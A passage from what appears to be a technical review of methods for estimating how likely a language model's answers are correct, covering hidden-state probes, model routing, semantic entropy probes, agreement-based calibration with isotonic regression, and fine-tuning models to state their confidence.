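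Most uses also need a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs C and asking a person costs c. Letting the model answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C, where p is the estimated chance of success, so the question should go to the person whenever

p < 1 − c/C

If a mistake costs ten times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 0.9. The rule works only if p is calibrated.

### Results on familiar questions

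Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with two alternatives on TriviaQA. One was to ask the model for a percentage, with no training. The other was an "assessor", a classifier that never sees the model's hidden states. Its input is a text embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question, and its labels are the answering model's right and wrong answers. The AUROC values were:

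| Model | Written percentage | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570 | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.515 | 0.789 | 0.734 |

Asking the models for a percentage was close to useless, but they had not been trained to give one, so this is little evidence about a model that has. The assessor, a text classifier trained on the model's track record, beat the probe on five of the six models and may be enough for familiar kinds of question. The probe mostly did better on other kinds of factual question.

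In mathematics, by contrast, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe did better than a text classifier, although they used a weaker classifier that only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. On MATH, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and majority-vote labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.761 for the text classifier and 0.68 for question length.

Unlike all of these methods, the one that Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* doesn't need labels. "Query-level" uncertainty is their term for uncertainty about a question rather than a particular answer. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, yes or no, and compute the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply. They repeat the computation on the hidden states of earlier layers and tokens, using the model's ordinary output step, and take a weighted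 average that favors the last layer and the last token.

On a set of GSM8K problems with an 8B Llama model, the best single position was at layer 27 and an earlier token. But finding the best position requires labeled questions, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. They report that the average separates questions the model can answer from those it can't better than several baselines do, on both factual and mathematical questions. However, nothing in the method ensures that a "Yes" probability of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% success rate, so using it to estimate marginal accuracy would still require some labels for recalibration.

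### Why long reasoning makes prediction harder

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on gpt-oss-20b at each of its three effort settings. As effort rose, the accuracy of a majority vote of five went from 86.6% to 92.0% on MATH, but the probe's AUROC, averaged over three datasets, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The average hides large differences:

| Dataset (test questions) | Accuracy: low / medium / high | Probe AUROC: low / medium / high |
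|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 86.6% / 91.4% / 92.0% | 0.848 / 0.842 / 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.0% / 93.3% / 94.4% | 0.767 / 0.660 / 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% / 83.3% / 93.3% | 0.731 / 0.600 / 0.375 |
| AMC (2,975), not in the average | 60.3% / 77.8% / 83.7% | 0.793 / 0.735 / 0.691 |

The steepest drop, on AIME, is almost meaningless because the model missed only 2 of the 30 problems at high effort, so the AUROC is computed from just 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of missed and solved problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network recovers much of the loss at high effort, averaging an AUROC of 0.76 against the linear probe's 0.64. This gain comes entirely from the same two missed problems, and the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

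The AMC result is much more solid, and the probe for the share of correct samples weakened there too. The Spearman correlation between its predictions and the measured shares fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 and then 0.40, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and around 0 means they are unrelated. The probe's AUROC was also lower for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason at length than for the ordinary chat version, at 0.739 versus 0.838 on MATH and 0.640 versus 0.777 on GSM8K. But the probe did not weaken on MATH across gpt-oss-20b's settings, so longer reasoning doesn't always make its predictions worse.

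Some of the loss probably comes from the labels. A model that succeeds more often produces fewer failures to learn from. If the 640 AMC training questions resemble the test questions, the model failed about 250 at low effort and about 100 at high effort. Five samples are also too few to rank questions that the model nearly always gets right. At a marginal accuracy of 0.95, all five samples are correct 77% of the time, so most of these questions get the same label. More samples per question or more questions would help with both problems.

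A second cause would remain even with perfect labels. The probe uses the result of a single pass over the question. At high effort, the model then writes a long trace, with another pass for every token, and may find a method, correct a mistake or go wrong as it does so. Marginal accuracy is already fixed when the question ends, but working it out may require much of the computation in the trace. If the model solves a problem almost at once, one pass may contain most of the evidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the decline to a different pattern, in which trace length increasingly follows how hard students find a problem, even when the model solves it easily. They observed this pattern but didn't show that it causes the decline.

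If evidence of success appears during the trace, a probe should improve once the trace begins. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the first few tokens of reasoning. With Qwen3-8B on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so most of that signal must come from the question.

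The AUROC of 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks, because a predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would already reach 0.77. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Within those groups, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. After 32 tokens these rose to 0.84 and 0.76, which suggests that the start of a trace adds some predictive information. David also cut traces off at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that length. An unfinished trace probably counted as wrong, so the probe may partly have predicted which problems need long solutions.

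### Learning from confidence after the answer

A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer usually predicts correctness better, but only once the model has done the work. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used such a probe to train one that reads only the question. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the question with an instruction to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. It then solves the problem, and a second prompt asks for the probability that its answer is right. Kale saved the hidden state at the last token of each confidence prompt.
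2. He trained a "teacher" probe on the states from the second prompt, using whether the answer was right as the label.
3. He trained a "student" probe on the states from the first prompt, using the teacher's probabilities as labels and squared error as the loss.

The trained student needs only the question. Kale compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers before fitting, tried every eighth layer, and chose the layer with the lowest ECE on validation questions. He tested five open models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters at temperature 0.

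The gain must come from less noisy labels, since the teacher's labels contain nothing about the question that the student's input lacks. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the student, 60% of answers are right. Labels of 0 and 1 then have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If a calibrated teacher instead gives 0.8 to two thirds of these answers and 0.2 to the rest, its labels also average 0.6, but their variance is only 0.08. The ideal student outputs 0.6 with either set of labels, but it needs less data to learn this from the teacher's. The student also learns any bias in the teacher's labels.

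Averaged over the five models, the AUROC values were:

| Subject | Question-only probe, trained on right/wrong labels | Question-only probe, trained by the teacher | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the student closed 58% of the gap between the directly trained probe and the teacher on factual recall, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because he averaged over models in a different order. Calibration also improved, with ECE on factual recall falling from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the teacher. Even the teacher was weak in mathematics, so the student had little to learn from it.

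Kale also reports that the student beats a directly trained probe with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison favors the student, because its teacher had trained on the full training set of roughly a thousand labeled answers. The table gives a fairer comparison because both probes use the same training set. He estimates that getting confidence after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as getting it from the question. The difference would be far larger for a model that writes long traces.

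### Routing questions between models

Routing means sending each question to one of several models that differ in price and ability. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model i in a pool of five: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and gpt-oss-20b at its three effort settings. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

p_i − λ · c_i

where p_i is the probe's estimated chance of success, c_i is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a cost of 0.1, an expensive one has 0.3, and λ is 0.5. On a question where the estimates are 0.70 and 0.90, the values are 0.65 and 0.75, so the question goes to the expensive model. On an easier one, with estimates of 0.95 and 0.97, they are 0.90 and 0.82, and the cheap model gets it.

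For the 5,000 MATH test questions, with a majority vote of five answers each and a hosting company's prices, the results were:

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for everything | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 (cost ignored) | 93.0% | $28.37 |

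With λ = 0.1, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, including the small cost of having every model process every question. High effort reached 92.0% for $40.00, so the router saved about 70%. But high effort is a poor benchmark, because medium effort costs 71% less, is only 0.6 points less accurate, and needs no probes. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ = 0.2 saved 12% and answered about 15 more of the 5,000 questions correctly. A simpler rule, which sent a question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to gpt-oss-20b at medium effort whenever the estimate for the smaller model was below 0.6, matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost.

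On the other two benchmarks, the gains depended on how much the models differed. On AIME 2025, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort for about a third less money, though the benchmark has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as any model in the pool and nearly the cheapest, so the best policy was to use it for every problem. The router cost slightly more for the same accuracy.

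Lugoloobi and colleagues also calculated that a router given every outcome in advance would score 95.7% on MATH for $6.37. Better probes could close only part of the gap to this result, because even an exact estimate of marginal accuracy does not show whether a particular vote came out right.

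## Predicting agreement from one finished answer, without an answer key

A predictor that runs after the model has finished can use the response itself, so it can score two answers to the same question differently, which an estimate made from the question alone cannot do. Kale's teacher probe worked this way, but it learned from right and wrong answers, and many questions people ask a model have no answer key. Researchers can instead train on the model's agreement with itself. They sample several answers to each training question, measure how well they agree, and train a small predictor to estimate that agreement from a single response.

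### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. They built the labels in four steps:

1. The model answered each question once, always taking the most likely token, and they saved its hidden states.
2. The model answered the same question ten more times at temperature 1.
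3. A smaller language model compared the ten answers. Two answers went into the same cluster if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.
4. They computed the entropy of the clusters, H = −Σ p · ln p, which for ten answers lies between 0 and 2.30.

The probes don't predict H itself. Kossen and colleagues turned it into a yes/no label, high or low, using the threshold that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. That threshold minimizes

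Σ_low (H_j − mean of the low group)² + Σ_high (H_j − mean of the high group)²

For six questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3, the best threshold lies between 0.7 and 1.6, where the squared deviations from each group's mean add up to 0.49. Moving the threshold to between 0.3 and 0.7 raises that sum to 1.43. In tests, a threshold that put half of the questions in each group worked slightly worse than the best threshold, and early trials with graded labels brought no improvement.

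Kossen and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a hidden state, taken at either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. On four question-answering datasets, the probes at the end of the answer separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and those at the end of the question did slightly worse. Some of the high values probably come from recognizing the type of question. BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, contains many yes/no questions, which leave little room for answers to vary, so a probe that only recognized such questions would score well.

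One experiment suggests that the probes track more than the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to its TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's outputs, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

On familiar kinds of question, the entropy probes predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probes, which were trained with an answer key. Each kind of probe had the higher AUROC in three of the six combinations of model and answer length. The correctness probes led by at most 0.020 and the entropy probes by at most 0.028. That is a good result for labels that need no key, but each label required ten extra responses.

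However, an output of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the question belongs to the high-entropy group, and converting this into a probability of being right would take a further set of labeled questions. The entropy label also applies to the question as a whole, so in the running example 42 and 36 get the same label, although the model favors 42. Ten identical answers get the label "low" whether they are right or wrong.

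Entropy probes have done worse on code. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained them on three small models, clustering programs by their behavior. The correlation between the probe's output and passing the tests was between −0.20 and −0.48, which is in the right direction but weak. The share of sampled programs that passed the tests, a direct estimate of marginal accuracy, correlated with passing at 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30 for the same models. When they used the probe to decide which programs the model should rewrite, accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in every setup. The reported changes are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests a test set of 31 problems, so each loss is probably one to three problems.

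### Training on pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues instead train their predictor on the agreement rate, a probability specific to each answer. They call the method BASC (Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration). An earlier version, titled *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, used offline sampling to derive a consistency target and then trained a predictor on it. The current version needs only pairs of answers, because the errors in single yes/no matches cancel out across questions.

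The procedure starts with a set of unlabeled questions, which Zollo and colleagues split in half.

1. **Sampling.** For each question, the model writes one response, the anchor, at the temperature recommended for ordinary use (0.6). It then writes one or more comparison responses at a slightly higher temperature (0.7), so that they vary more. Each comparison yields a 1 if its answer matches the anchor's and a 0 if it doesn't.
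2. **Learning a score.** On the first half, a logistic model learns to predict the matches from h, the hidden state at the last token of the anchor. Its output is f = σ(w · h + b). The fit minimizes the log loss over the individual matches, plus a penalty on large weights.
3. **Recalibration.** On the second half, with one comparison per question, a one-dimensional map learns to turn f into a confidence.
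4. **Use.** For a new question, the model writes one response. The logistic model computes f from its hidden state, and the map converts f into the confidence.

Zollo and colleagues put 200 questions in each half. With one comparison per question, training takes about 800 responses, the same number as sampling 100 answers to each of eight questions when the model is used.

The second step is optional, since any score computed from a single response can be recalibrated directly. Zollo and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the whole response's token probabilities, which leaves all 400 questions for recalibration. The method works even for models whose internals are inaccessible, if an outside model supplies the hidden states.

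### Isotonic recalibration

The logistic model needs recalibrating because it has far more weights than the 200 questions it was trained on, so its outputs can be too extreme on new questions even with the penalty. Testing it on held-out questions shows how far off the outputs are.

BASC corrects them with isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower confidence. Sort the n held-out questions by score, and let B_i be 1 if the two answers to question i match and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the values c_i that minimize

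Σ_i (B_i − c_i)², subject to c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_n

A simple algorithm, pool adjacent violators, finds the solution. It starts with every question in a block of its own. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives all their questions the combined average, and it repeats this until no block is out of order. With eight held-out questions, it might work out like this:

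| Score | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The match at 0.48 comes before two misses, so the three questions merge and each gets a confidence of 1/3. The miss at 0.88 merges with the two matches before it in the same way, which lowers their confidence. A new answer takes the confidence of the nearest score in the table, so a score of 0.60 gets a confidence of 0.33.

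The last column shows a weakness, because a score of 0.97 would get a confidence of 1 based on a single match. With 200 questions the top block will usually be larger, but the confidence will still be exactly 1 if every pair in it happens to match.

Like Platt scaling, isotonic regression barely changes the ranking of answers, because merging blocks creates ties but never reverses the order of two scores. In the tests, the AUROC of the token probabilities fell from 0.655 to 0.647 after recalibration.

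Zollo and colleagues compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling, temperature scaling (which adjusts the sharpness of the score with a single number) and histogram binning (which averages the matches within each of ten bins). For the learned score, isotonic regression did about as well as the two scaling methods and better than binning. For token probabilities, it beat all three, probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement has a shape that one or two adjustable numbers can't fit.

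### What the guarantee covers

Isotonic regression also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Write C for the confidence that BASC reports, S for the answer's agreement rate, and n for the number of held-out questions. Then

E[ |E[S | C] − C| ] = O_p( n^(−1/6) · √(log n) )

The left side is the calibration error with respect to agreement, averaged over new questions of the same kind. The right side means that, with high probability, this error is at most a constant multiple of n^(−1/6) · √(log n), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

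In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved this result for yes/no outcomes in general. It carries over to the agreement rate without any loss because, among answers with the same confidence, the expected share of matches equals the average agreement rate.

The first part treats each block's confidence as a sample estimate. This confidence is the share of matches among the block's held-out questions, so its error is sampling noise. With n questions split among k blocks, the total error is at most about √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so it is small when the map has few blocks relative to n.

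The second part of the argument uses the yes/no labels to limit the number of blocks. The average of a block with b questions is a fraction with b in the denominator. Blocks of one question can only have the values 0 and 1, blocks of two add only 1/2, and blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3. To get more distinct values, the algorithm needs larger blocks, which use up the questions. For example, 18 outcomes can produce at most seven values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, from blocks of 1, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1 questions. Rossellini and colleagues show that the maximum grows as about 0.88 · n^(2/3). Substituting this for k and ignoring the constant gives √(n^(2/3)/n) = n^(−1/6). If the labels could take any value between 0 and 1, every question might keep its own block, and the argument would fail.

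The guarantee requires few assumptions. The held-out questions must be independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and must have played no part in learning the score. The score doesn't have to be informative, and agreement doesn't have to rise with it. An uninformative score produces a nearly flat map, which is calibrated but gives the user no information about individual answers. Platt scaling can't have such a guarantee because it generally gives each score a different output, so no two answers share a value whose accuracy could be checked on the held-out data.

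But the guarantee is very weak in practice. The factor n^(−1/6) halves only when n grows 64-fold. With the constants from the proof, 200 held-out questions and a 95% probability, the bound is about 12, although calibration error cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only with more than a billion questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight at the sizes they used. Rossellini and colleagues expect the true error to be much smaller, since the number of blocks in their simulations grew only as n^(1/3), which would make the error shrink roughly as n^(−1/3). That faster rate has not been proved, so the evidence for BASC's calibration at realistic sizes is experimental.

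The guarantee also covers agreement alone. If Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the earlier bound on the gap between confidence and accuracy is an instance of the triangle inequality:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The guarantee controls only the first term on the right, the gap between confidence and agreement.

### Results on 36 pairings of model and dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters: five Qwen3 models, two from Nvidia's Nemotron family and two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and PolyMath (which covers eight languages), and three datasets of factual questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Three of the models didn't reliably follow the answer format on the factual questions, so the results for those datasets cover only the other six, which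 makes 36 pairs of model and dataset in total. Accuracy ranged from 20.5% to 95%. The figures below are averages over ten random splits of each dataset into 400 training questions and 600 test questions.

| Method | ECE | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
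| BASC, 2 responses per training question | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC, 5 responses per training question | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement over 100 samples at test time | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same two steps, trained with an answer key | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

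BASC cut the ECE of token probabilities by more than half using a single response per new question. The raw methods got much worse on datasets where the model was less accurate, while BASC's error stayed comparatively stable. Stated confidence came last on all five measures even with the best of ten candidate prompts, though the models had not been trained to state their confidence.

BASC has a lower ECE than the 100-sample agreement it learned to imitate, probably because a blurrier estimate averages out some of agreement's errors. Suppose half of a model's answers have an agreement rate of 0.9 but are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a rate of 0.3 but are right 40% of the time. Reporting the exact agreement rates gives an ECE of 0.1. A predictor that can't tell the halves apart and reports 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of 0, because 60% of all the answers are right. Such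 averaging would also explain why the token-probability version has the lowest ECE of the three even though it ranks answers worst.

The Brier score, which penalizes blurry estimates, ranks the three in the opposite order. It also shows how little BASC distinguishes between answers. Giving every answer the model's overall accuracy on that dataset would produce an average Brier score of 0.170, based on the accuracies Zollo and colleagues report. Token probabilities do worse than this constant, at 0.222, and BASC does only slightly better, at 0.162 or 0.159. Matching the constant without an answer key is an achievement, since computing the constant requires one. But most of BASC's improvement over token probabilities comes from estimating overall accuracy better.

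BASC also falls short of agreement over 100 samples in AUROC, at about 0.70 against 0.84. Its AUROC lead over token probabilities was statistically significant with five responses per training question but not with two.

Training the same two steps on correctness labels closed only part of this gap, raising the AUROC to 0.732, so agreement labels account for a small share of the loss. The rest must come from using one response instead of 100, or from training on so few questions. The hidden state after one trace may contain little information about where other traces would have ended. The training set may also have been too small, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes needed about 2,560 questions to match their full training set, while BASC's score was trained on 200. Zollo and colleagues didn't test larger training sets, so their results can't separate the two causes.

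Taking more samples at test time would hardly help. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of a sampled agreement rate into sampling noise and the squared distance between the true agreement rate and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). At 100 samples, the noise is at most 0.0025, so nearly all of the 0.125 in the table comes from the squared distance, which more samples don't reduce.

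Zollo and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. A logistic model trained on all 400 questions, with no recalibration, had roughly twice the ECE of the full method, whether it learned from 2, 5, 10 or 20 responses per question. The full method trained on only half of the questions and used the rest for recalibration, which was the better use of the data. When they kept the recalibration but replaced the logistic model with a linear regression on averaged agreement rates, AUROC, which measures ranking, fell significantly at up to ten responses per question.

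### Choosing which answers to withhold

A system can use the confidence to decide which questions to answer and which to pass to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model is right 67% of the time, the average over the 36 pairings, withholding the lowest-scoring half of its answers raises accuracy on the rest to about 80% with an AUROC of 0.70 and about 89% with an AUROC of 0.84. These figures assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The weaker predictor leaves nearly twice as many errors among the answers users see.

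Zollo and colleagues ran this test on all 36 pairings, withholding between 5% and 90% of the answers. BASC's learned score improved accuracy substantially more than token probabilities or stated confidence did over the whole range. Stated confidence stopped helping once the system withheld about half of the answers, perhaps because many of the rest shared the same top value. Zollo and colleagues left out the version of BASC that uses token probabilities because recalibration doesn't produce a new ranking.

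Recalibration does help the operator estimate accuracy. In the same test, BASC's average confidence was much closer to the actual accuracy than the alternatives' was, for both the answers the system kept and those it withheld. An operator who needs 90% accuracy can choose a cutoff from the confidences alone, without grading any answers, as long as agreement tracks correctness on those questions.

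The weak ranking is still a disadvantage when the cutoff is fixed in advance. The earlier cutoff of 0.9 applies when a mistake costs ten times as much as a person's time. On a task where the model is right 67% of the time, a calibrated predictor with an AUROC of 0.7 rarely reports 0.9 or higher, so most questions go to the person, including many that the model answered correctly. With 100 samples, the system could release more of those correct answers at the same cutoff.

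Withholding answers with low predicted agreement removes mostly those the model would not repeat, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones it makes consistently. On factual questions, a stricter cutoff would still leave many of these consistent mistakes.

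## Fine-tuning the model to state its confidence

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which users of commercial interfaces usually can't see. But anyone who can read the model's reply can see a confidence written in it, such as "80%". Models not trained to do this do it badly, and their stated confidence came last on every measure in Zollo and colleagues' tests. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned models to state their confidence more accurately, with the same kinds of labels used to train probes.

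### The basic recipe

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer a question and then state its confidence, as a number or in a phrase such as "high confidence". The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 answered 70% of one type correctly, every question of that type had a target of 70%. The trained model's confidence was well calibrated on CalibratedMath, a set of mathematics tasks that Lin et al. built, and moderately calibrated when the tasks differed from those in training.

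Pooling by type gives precise labels from little sampling. With 1,000 questions of a type, one answer each and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error of the label is 0.014. Ten samples of a single question give 0.14. But an easy and a hard question of the same type get the same target, so the model can meet its targets just by recognizing the type. Later methods label each question separately, in five steps:

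1. **Sample.** The model writes several traces and answers for each training question.
2. **Score.** The researchers compute the share of correct samples, or the agreement among them.
3. **Convert.** They turn the score into a percentage or a phrase.
4. **Append.** They attach this confidence to one of the model's own answers, often after a request such as "How confident are you in your previous answer?"
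5. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to write the confidence when it sees the question, the trace and the answer.

In the running example, if six of ten samples end at 42 and 42 is right, the label is 60. The training set can then include a trace that ends at 42 and one that ends at 36, both followed by "60".

Some versions train only on the tokens of the confidence:

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | all earlier text), summed over the confidence tokens

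The trace and the answer are part of the input but don't count toward the loss, so the model isn't trained to repeat them. That makes it fairly safe to include wrong answers, which supply most of the examples of low confidence.

The fine-tuning still changes weights that the model uses for reasoning. An optional penalty holds the other tokens near their original probabilities:

L_total = L + λ · Σ_t KL(p_new ‖ p_old), summed over the trace and answer tokens

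KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If the original model gave two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence for that token is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed.

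A probe outputs one value, and log loss pulls that value towards the average label. A language model that writes its confidence learns a separate probability for each number it could write, so the number it writes can be far from the average label. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, 60% have the label 95 and 40% have the label 5. The loss is lowest when the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. The average of this distribution is 59, but the model writes 95 if it always picks the most likely token, and 95 or 5 at random if it samples. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, would recover the 59, but this requires access to token probabilities.

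The loss also doesn't account for how far a prediction is from the label. When the label is 95, it penalizes probability placed on 90 as much as probability placed on 5. ConfTuner instead uses a loss modeled on the Brier score, which penalizes larger misses more.

### Uncertainty distillation

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, estimated confidence from how often a model's sampled answers agreed, then used an answer key to correct the estimates. For each of 20,000 questions, they sampled 100 answers from the model, grouped the equivalent ones, and computed each group's share of the samples. The questions were multiple choice, so grouping took little more than extracting the chosen option and ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization.

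They then used isotonic regression to map each answer's share to the observed accuracy of answers with similar shares. They divided the corrected probabilities into five equal ranges, labeled them from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and appended the matching phrase to the answer. If answers with a share of 0.6 were right 45% of the time and answers with a share of 0.4 were right 15% of the time, then 42 would get "medium confidence" and 36 would get "very low confidence".

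The May 2025 version of the paper gives these AUROC values for two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations:

| Model and benchmark | Asked for confidence, no training | Token probabilities | Semantic clustering, 20 samples | Uncertainty distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
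| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.601 | 0.784 |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.627 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

The trained models beat a method that samples 20 answers for every new question, although the comparison is somewhat unfair. Hager and colleagues sorted the other methods' scores into five bins to match the five phrases, which creates ties and usually lowers AUROC. They didn't report ECE because the phrases have no obvious numerical values.

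Without the isotonic map, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA fell from 0.784 to 0.680. The map is increasing, so it can't reverse the order of two answers, but it does change which phrase each one gets. If most answers have shares above 0.8, those answers all start out as "very high confidence", and the map can spread them over several phrases. The map made no real difference for two small models whose shares already matched their accuracy.

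Unlike the version that trains only on confidence tokens, Hager and colleagues' loss covers the whole reply, including the answer. Wrong answers in the training set therefore teach the model to give wrong answers. They measured this with a T5 model, a small older model from Google, by varying the number of wrong answers per question:

| Wrong answers allowed per question | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
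| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% |

For the larger models, they allowed at most one. It is hard to tell whether those models also lost accuracy. After training, Llama got 53.2% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 61.3% when the untrained model was asked for an answer and a confidence. But the untrained model's accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 61.3% across the baselines, so the prompt alone may account for much of the difference.

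The labels also have to come from questions that the model hasn't trained on. Hager and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, which had seen the labeling questions in its earlier training. Its stated confidence had a lower AUROC than its token probabilities (0.873 versus 0.892). In a similar model that hadn't seen the questions, stated confidence had the higher AUROC (0.751 versus 0.667). A model may answer memorized questions more consistently and accurately than new ones, in which case the labels don't reflect its accuracy on new questions.

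Nearly all of the compute went into producing the labels. Sampling for SocialIQA took 350 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, while fine-tuning Llama took three hours on two of them. Hager and colleagues found on a reading-comprehension benchmark that using too few samples lowered AUROC substantially, with diminishing returns from adding more. This is consistent with the argument that one noisy label per question is enough, because that argument relies on comparing the answer with a second, independent one. Hager and colleagues count the answer itself in its share, so with a single sample every answer has a share of 1.

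### Ten samples per question on word problems

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used far less data, about 750 GSM8K questions. They sampled ten traces per question and set the label to the percentage whose answers matched the answer key. After the model wrote a trace and an answer, they asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They trained only on the confidence tokens, without the KL penalty, and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

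On the GSM8K test questions, both models improved on every measure:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 0.207 | 0.255 | 0.506 | 68.7% | 227 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 0.057 | 0.145 | 0.813 | 71.3% | 289 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 0.193 | 0.292 | 0.496 | 67.9% | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 0.055 | 0.229 | 0.677 | 69.6% | 292 |

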